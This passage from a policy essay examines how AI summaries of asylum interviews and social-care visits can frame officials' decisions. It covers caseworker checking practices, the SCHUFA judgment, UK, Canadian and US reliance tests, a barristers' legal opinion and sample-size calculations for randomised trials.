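| 22% (live, first look) | 220 | 44 | 110 |

The Home Office could replace the invented figures with real ones by planting known errors in summaries of closed cases, asking caseworkers to review them and counting how many they find. The calculation would then show whether it would gain more by raising that number or by buying a better model to lower the share of flawed summaries.

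No such rate exists for a frame. The two summaries of the 81-year-old woman contain no false sentences, so by this measure neither is flawed and reviewers have nothing to catch. An agency could call a summary flawed if it leaves out a fact that would have changed the decision. But that judgment depends on what the official would have decided had she seen the fact, and two competent officials may lawfully differ.

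An agency can instead measure the shift in decisions by giving different managers different versions of the same memo. Suppose, to invent another figure, that a slightly rosy style in 1,000 care memos reduces each person's care by half an hour a week. The council would provide 500 fewer hours a week, and an auditor who checked every line of every memo would find nothing wrong. One of the 18 errors could easily do more harm to a single person than losing half an hour of care a week, but somebody could find the error.

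### How social workers check their own notes

A social worker can check a note of her own visit against her memory, which an asylum caseworker with somebody else's transcript cannot do. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, examined how this works in practice through 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, in a study covering 17 councils in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a care law organisation. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, said in a webinar that most interviewees were social workers and the rest were senior council managers and experts from industry and universities (CELCIS, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*).

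Most of the social workers were glad to have the tools. Some thought the tools had halved the time they spent producing documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here and there. People told Bruff that they were working normal hours for the first time in years. In Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one social worker says they no longer turn on their laptop at weekends. Others said that they listened better without a notebook, and that the software caught details they would have forgotten. Fuller notes protect against omission, a benefit that is easy to overlook when comparing AI drafts with an ideal note.

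The same people found serious mistakes. One tool recorded signs of suicidal ideation in someone who had never mentioned suicide. The social worker noticed, removed the passage and said it "could have had implications further on down the road". Other drafts had the wrong names. One social worker described text going onto a child's file unread, including somebody talking about their cat.

Another example from Bruff is closer to framing. A draft included the weather or the family's pets when the social worker wanted it to focus on the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. Even if the remarks about the weather were all accurate, the draft was a poor account of the conversation. The social worker was best placed to see that because they had been in the room.

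How carefully people check a draft depends on personal habit. Some interviewees went through it line by line and took so long that they saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the council's system. A two-minute read will probably catch an invented suicide risk, because it is startling, but is unlikely to catch a tone that is slightly too cheerful throughout. Parker makes the same point about low-level gender bias, which social workers may find harder to spot than false content.

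No interviewees told the researchers that errors were getting through in their own work, but several had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' records. People probably overrate their own checking, since each of them is also someone else's colleague, although the institute may have happened to interview the more careful workers.

Councils mostly weren't measuring any of this. They counted hours saved, assessments completed and visits per worker, and seldom connected the records to what happened to the people in them. One manager wanted to test whether staff could go from one home visit a day to two. A few better-resourced councils did more, and some involved people with experience of care. When time saved is the measure, the tool looks more successful with a social worker who pastes in a draft after two minutes than with one who reads it line by line.

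Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, has tried to add more checks. Stephen Morgan, its director of social work, told the webinar that staff must edit every note and take ownership of it, and that line managers then check that records are personal to the child and don't look AI-written. According to Morgan, the pilot saved staff up to nine hours a week on average. The style check has a good purpose, because people who ask for their files years later deserve better than boilerplate. But in the Australian child protection case, strange language helped alert the department's lawyer. Editing a draft until it sounds human removes that warning and can leave the selection of facts unchanged.

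The public does value the check. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which carers in England read one of several versions of a care assessment. In one, a social worker took notes by hand. In another, AI wrote the summary and a social worker checked it. A third had an AI summary but didn't mention a check. The carers weren't told how long the check took. Ratings dropped on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. The checked AI version did better than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the council had enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on treating the person assessed as an individual. A human check can therefore make a process more acceptable whether or not it removes the draft's influence.

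### When the draft changes the person checking it

Checking a draft depends on the reviewer having her own view to compare it with, and an experiment on writing assistants suggests that using one may change that view. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people online to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their attitudes.

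The assistant changed what people wrote, which isn't very surprising, since a writer in a hurry may accept a sentence without believing it. But it also shifted the opinions the writers gave in the survey afterwards.

Something similar could happen to a social worker who edits a note saying that a mother "engaged well". By the time the social worker signs it, she may think the mother did engage well. She would then be checking the draft against an opinion that the draft had helped to form, and the two would match.

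The experiment differs from casework in several ways. The researchers built an assistant to take a side, whereas a council's summariser may be biased unintentionally. Many people have weak opinions about social media, while a social worker has met the family and may have to defend her assessment in court. The participants also wrote only one post each, whereas a social worker may edit several AI drafts a week for years. The experiment can't show whether this practice would make her more or less resistant to the drafts' influence.

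Readers of AI-assisted text may also get a distorted idea of its author. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion as a systematic difference in how people perceive writers and their opinions, caused by the writers' use of AI. It asks whether designers can reduce this distortion without making users like the tools less. Councils face the same difficulty. Several social workers in the Ada Lovelace study found AI notes "very academic and very formal". A manager who reads a formal note may not be able to tell how worried the social worker was, but a social worker with six more notes to finish may still prefer it to her own.

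### Ways to improve the check

Some proposed remedies have already failed in related research. The easiest, reminding officials to disregard something, didn't work on the American judges. A banner above each draft warning that it may be one-sided would be a similar reminder, and a caseworker who saw it every day would stop noticing it.

Instructing the model is no safer than checking its draft. When Alessa and colleagues told a model to be unbiased, its summaries got worse. Making officials justify their decisions has had mixed results in experiments on anchoring.

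Forming a view before seeing the tool's output has better support, though the evidence comes from scores rather than drafted text. Hotline workers in Allegheny County read the report before the score and caught many faulty scores. The Douglas County teams worked in the same order but mostly explained away scores they disagreed with. So this order helps officials resist a tool's mistakes, but it also leads them to dismiss good advice that conflicts with their own view.

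A social worker could easily form her own view first by writing three lines about her main concerns before she opens the draft. For its staff to do the same, the Disclosure and Barring Service would have to change when its software adds the summary. An asylum caseworker who didn't conduct the interview would have to read the transcript before the summary, which would use up some or all of the 23 minutes.

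Links from each sentence to its source would help caseworkers find errors. The designers of the asylum summariser left them out of the pilot to keep it technically simple, and some caseworkers said this was why they saved so little time. The Home Office's policy search tool did give references, and users found that it provided enough information and references for 82% of their queries. In the same survey, only 5% lacked confidence in its accuracy. That doesn't show that users checked the references, since a person who sees a footnote may trust the sentence without reading the source.

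A link can't help with a fact that the summary leaves out, because there is no sentence to attach it to. An agency could instead shade every passage of the transcript that the summary drew on. A caseworker could then read the unshaded pages, which in the 81-year-old woman's case include the conversation at the door. This would use up some of the time the summary saved, but she would know which passages she was skipping.

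Two-sided summaries address the framing more directly. The software would set out the facts that point towards more help and those that point towards less, so the untaken tablets would appear beside the neighbour's shopping. The justice social workers in the Scottish workshops valued ChatGPT for a similar reason, as a source of other viewpoints. In the EU, a provider could lose its exemption from high-risk classification by offering such a summary, since the European Commission's draft treats an asylum summariser as high-risk once it links the applicant's account to the legal test. A provider who wanted to avoid that classification would have a reason to leave the feature out.

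A language model asked for two sides also tends to produce two, whether or not the case has them. The Australian child protection report had to cover the family's strengths as well as the risks, and it listed the child's doll among the strengths.

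## Rules that ask how much a decision relied on an output

Under the European Commission's draft, a summariser falls outside the AI Act's high-risk tier largely because it only prepares a decision. In 2023 a German credit agency made a similar argument about its scores, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected it. The Court considered how lenders used a score, regardless of what the agency called it. Several other rules now in force also depend, in different ways, on the role an output plays in a decision.

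### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the lending decisions.

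This last point mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. People subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about its logic. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA owed OQ no such explanation, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

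In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling. As for the score's effects, the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges reasoned that treating the production of the score as a mere "preparatory act" would leave a gap in people's protection and let companies get round the law.

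The judges didn't define "strongly". The word came from the German court's question, and elsewhere the judges wrote of a score that plays a "determining role". MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that whether a score counts as a decision depends mainly on how much weight lenders give it, which the German court still had to establish in OQ's case. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and background information at another.

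### Whether a paragraph can play a determining role

An asylum caseworker might open an AI summary before turning to a 50-page interview transcript. If no human has edited the summary, it was produced as automatically as SCHUFA's scores. If she and her colleagues rarely looked beyond such summaries, a lawyer could argue that they were drawing strongly on them.

The lawyer would then have to prove that the decision relied on the output. A bank's refusals can be compared with its customers' scores, and if the bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, its reliance is obvious. A written summary has no score to compare with decisions, and two caseworkers could be strongly influenced by the same paragraph about a family feud yet reach opposite decisions.

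A plain summary is also probably not a "decision". The judges extended the word to cover a score that evaluates a person. A summary that only reports what the applicant said does not appear to evaluate them, though one that calls the account inconsistent does. The gap that worried the judges is also smaller here, because the Home Office holds the transcript and could show the applicant both the transcript and the summary.

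The care summary of the 81-year-old woman is further from the SCHUFA facts. A social worker edits it before the manager sets the woman's care hours, so it is no longer solely the software's work. That edit might take two minutes, and a court could disregard it if it was purely nominal, but the court would need evidence of how long the social worker spent on it and what she changed.

### The British test

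The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind British courts, though they may take account of it. The UK has since rewritten its own version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. It describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. People subject to a significant automated decision must be able to get information about it, put their side, have a human intervene and contest the result.

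The regulator, then the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained the test in draft guidance in March. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
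- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to be involved in every case, so spot checks aren't enough. The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of what the person did.

An asylum caseworker clearly has the authority and the discretion. Her training is harder to judge, since the Home Office has published little about what it tells staff. She takes the relevant data into account only if she reads the transcript. If she does, the decision is hers and the rules on automated decisions don't apply. The care manager probably meets these conditions too, because a social worker met the woman, edited the note and wrote or approved the memo.

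The ICO's criteria suit cases where a machine produces a result and a person can overturn it. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as often late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. A summariser produces no such result. An official can be completely free to decide and still be working from the facts the summariser selected, and none of the five criteria covers that selection.

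If a regulator or court found that a summary amounted to an automated decision, the agency might also have to withdraw its tool. Care files contain health data, and asylum files contain a great deal of information about religion, politics and sexuality. The ICO explains that an organisation can base automated decisions on such data only with explicit consent or on a few narrow legal grounds. The prospect of withdrawal gives regulators and courts a reason to accept a fairly low level of human involvement as enough to avoid that finding.

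The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a consultation draft that will feed into a statutory code on AI. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. The Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the existing test of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

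### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government uses a much wider test. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". A department that uses one for administrative decisions must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels based on the stakes of the decision and the design of the system. Duties such as notice, explanation and outside review increase with the level, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision.

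The asylum summary would probably count, since its purpose is to help somebody judge a claim. The care summary probably would too if a federal department used it, although Canadian provinces run home care and the directive doesn't govern them. Nobody has to prove how far the official relied on either document. The drawback is that the rule is vague about more basic tools, because a good search engine also assists judgement.

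The US Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, classes federal agencies' AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and give people a way to appeal. The memo gave agencies a year to put these practices in place, and it allows waivers.

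The principal basis for an American asylum officer's decision is the interview if she reads all of it, and the AI summary if she reads only that. The principal basis could therefore differ between two officers using the same software, but the agency has to classify the use as a whole.

The care memo has a better claim to be a principal basis, since the manager may have nothing else to go on. But the memo is partly the social worker's, and the AI's share of it depends on how much she rewrote. (The federal memo wouldn't apply directly, because the states run most publicly funded home care.)

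The table sets the four tests side by side, as if each applied to both documents.

| Test | Asylum summary | Care summary |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA: officials draw strongly on an automated output | Arguable if caseworkers rarely go beyond it, but hard to prove | Unlikely if the social worker really edits it |
| UK: no meaningful human involvement | Not met if the caseworker reads the evidence | Almost certainly not met |
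| Canada: the tool assists an official's judgement | Probably met | Probably met |
| US: the output is a principal basis for the decision | Depends on how much of the transcript the officer reads | Arguable, because the manager works from the memo |

Only the Canadian test clearly catches both, and it does so by dropping the question of degree.

### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

British law can apply to these tools in other ways. *The use of artificial intelligence tools by government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, sets these out for the Home Office's summariser and the policy search tool. The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, which dates from February 2026, two months before the summariser went live.

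The barristers' main concern is that both tools create new text. For long transcripts, they propose software that labels passages, for instance by marking the paragraphs that mention torture. This software can also miss a paragraph, but it sends the caseworker to the applicant's own words instead of a substitute for them.

Much of the opinion concerns a caseworker's legal duty to weigh everything material in an asylum claim. Courts examine asylum decisions with special care, and a decision may be unlawful if the caseworker relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact. The barristers see no problem if she also reads all the source material but, like Illingworth, they doubt that caseworkers always do so if the tool saves time.

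That concession supports much of the low-risk view. The barristers treat reading everything as the remedy, but the experiments on judges suggest that people can do so and still lean towards whatever they saw first. A refusal influenced in that way would still comply with the law as the barristers describe it. They also accept that, as far as is publicly known, caseworkers aren't handing their decisions over to the software.

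The barristers' argument about fairness doesn't depend on what the caseworker read. They think applicants have a common law right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and how, and to see the summary. An applicant is well placed to notice if the summary leaves out a detention. The barristers think withholding this information is "likely to be unlawful". They also expect breaches of data protection law if summaries are inaccurate or if applicants can't see and correct them. There is an exemption for immigration control, but they can't presently see how it would apply.

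The equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to give due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and the barristers read this as a duty to inquire. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached it by failing to check whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had to show that a biased match had led to a particular arrest. The Home Office carried out an equality assessment for the pilot but declined to publish it, so the barristers couldn't be satisfied that it had met the duty. They add that the Home Office must make reasonable inquiries into a tool's accuracy and its effect on the quality of decisions before adopting it.

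The Home Office says its tools "do not, and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process". The barristers agree that the law doesn't allow the tools to do this, but doubt that it never happens in practice. In reply to a freedom of information request, the department said it wouldn't tell applicants about the summariser because it is an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. It also withheld the model's prompt, citing cyber security.

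The government has since partly answered one criticism. The barristers could find no clear guidance that staff must fully consider the source material, but in April the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that staff are required to read all the evidence. His statement doesn't address whether the summary should be disclosed to the applicant. If the summary has no effect on the decision, disclosing it would do little harm, and if it has some effect, the applicant has a good reason to see it.

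The barristers wrote the opinion to argue one side for a client that campaigns on the issue, and they worked from public information. No court has ruled on these arguments. The fairness argument looks stronger to me than the one about relevant facts, because a judge could accept it without deciding what a caseworker had been thinking.

 

### What a reliance test costs

Reliance tests are attractive because they depend on how caseworkers use an output, but they are hard to apply. A supplier can't know before it sells a summariser whether caseworkers will read more than the summary, and this will vary between them. Some social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed checked drafts line by line, while others took two minutes. A rule based on reliance would either regulate the same product differently for caseworkers in the same office or need an average level of reliance, which nobody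 has measured.

The agency also holds most of the evidence, and it avoids duties if that evidence shows little reliance. It can write a policy requiring staff to read everything, and cite it. A person trying to prove reliance would need reading times, drafts and the outcomes of other people's cases. OQ had a German court's finding that banks nearly always followed the score, but an asylum applicant who doesn't know that a summary exists has no comparable evidence.

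A risk tier avoids most of this because the supplier knows its duties before the first sale. That certainty may determine whether a small company enters the market.

A draft can also influence a decision without being relied on. A manager who sees a draft plan and then reads the whole file can truthfully say that she relied on the file, even if the plan's figure led her to award fewer hours. A test built around "principal basis" or "draws strongly" would miss this influence, just as a tier would. Replacing tiers with reliance tests would catch officials who skip the source, but would do much less about framing.

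### Measures that need no new tier

*Humans in the lead* (2026), which the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that decisions outside Article 22 will often still carry duties of human review and transparency.

The easiest option is to tell people that an AI summary exists. One sentence in the interview invitation or the assessment letter would be enough, and they could then ask for the summary.

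Letting people correct the summary before the decision costs more, because asylum applicants may need a translation and some will want a lawyer to look at it. But it is also the best available check for omissions. An applicant who was detained for two days can tell that the summary has left this out without searching 50 pages. Article 16 of the EU and UK GDPR already lets people have incomplete personal data completed, including by adding a statement of their own.

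Correction will work less well for people who play down their needs. The 81-year-old woman might read "she is managing fine" and not correct it, because she said it. Her daughter would be better at checking it, if the woman agreed to show her.

Agencies should also keep the first draft, the final version and the edits between them. The ICO already wants a record of what the human did, and without the draft a tribunal can't tell whether a phrase came from the official or the software. Newcastle's supplier deletes its drafts after at most 120 days. Data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary, so agencies might sensibly delete these records when the period for complaints and appeals ends.

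Testing with altered files needs no caseworkers. An agency could make two copies of each of 200 transcripts from closed cases, add the same decisive fact near the beginning of one copy and near the end of the other, and count how many of the tool's summaries kept it. If 190 kept the fact when it came early and only 150 when it came late, the agency would know that the tool tends to omit facts that come late. It could run the test before buying the tool and again whenever the supplier changed the model. Swapping names or sexes in the same files would test for bias between groups.

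### Random assignment and how many cases it takes

Testing the software on altered files shows how it behaves, but measuring its effect on decisions requires a randomised trial like the one in Colorado, with summaries instead of scores.

Suppose that caseworkers grant half of all claims without a summary, and the agency wants to be able to detect a rise to 55% with one. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is:

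n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two grant rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. With 0.50 and 0.55:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

Allowing for a few withdrawn claims, that is about 1,600 cases in each group. Smaller shifts need far more.

| Grant rate without and with a summary | Cases needed in each group |
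|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 53% | about 4,350 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |

The asylum pilot had only 95 cases without the tool. But the Home Office could process 3,200 cases in about a week, based on Open Rights Group's estimate that it processed 70,000 from April to July. The Disclosure and Barring Service's triage team, with 1,200 referrals a month, would need just under three months.

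Councils would find it harder to detect an effect. If weekly care hours typically vary by about eight hours from person to person (an invented figure), a council would need about 4,000 people in each group to detect an average cut of half an hour. Most councils would have to pool their cases with those of other councils that used the same tool.

If an agency randomises by case, using summaries on some cases may change how caseworkers read the rest, a weakness Wang and Baiocchi identified. The agency could randomise caseworkers instead, but one person's decisions tend to be alike, so each extra case adds less information. With 20 cases per caseworker and a modest correlation of 0.05 between one caseworker's decisions, the required sample nearly doubles, to about 3,040 cases and 150 caseworkers in each group.

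Summaries could change individual decisions without changing the overall grant rate. For example, they might turn 5% of cases from grants into refusals and another 5% from refusals into grants. To detect this, the agency could have pairs of caseworkers independently decide the same closed claims. In some pairs both would read only the transcript, and in others one would read the summary first. If the mixed pairs disagreed more often, the summaries would be changing decisions.

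A change in the grant rate wouldn't show which decisions were better. Summaries might raise the rate by drawing attention to evidence that tired readers had missed. Appeal results would help, but they take a long time. Experienced reviewers who didn't know which cases had summaries could assess a sample sooner.

Cases handled without the drafting tool would get the same treatment every case got until recently, though managers may feel uneasy about withholding something useful. Agencies also seldom give new software to everyone on the same day. A council with twelve social work teams could draw lots to decide which six start first, then compare the care hours the two halves award until the others join.
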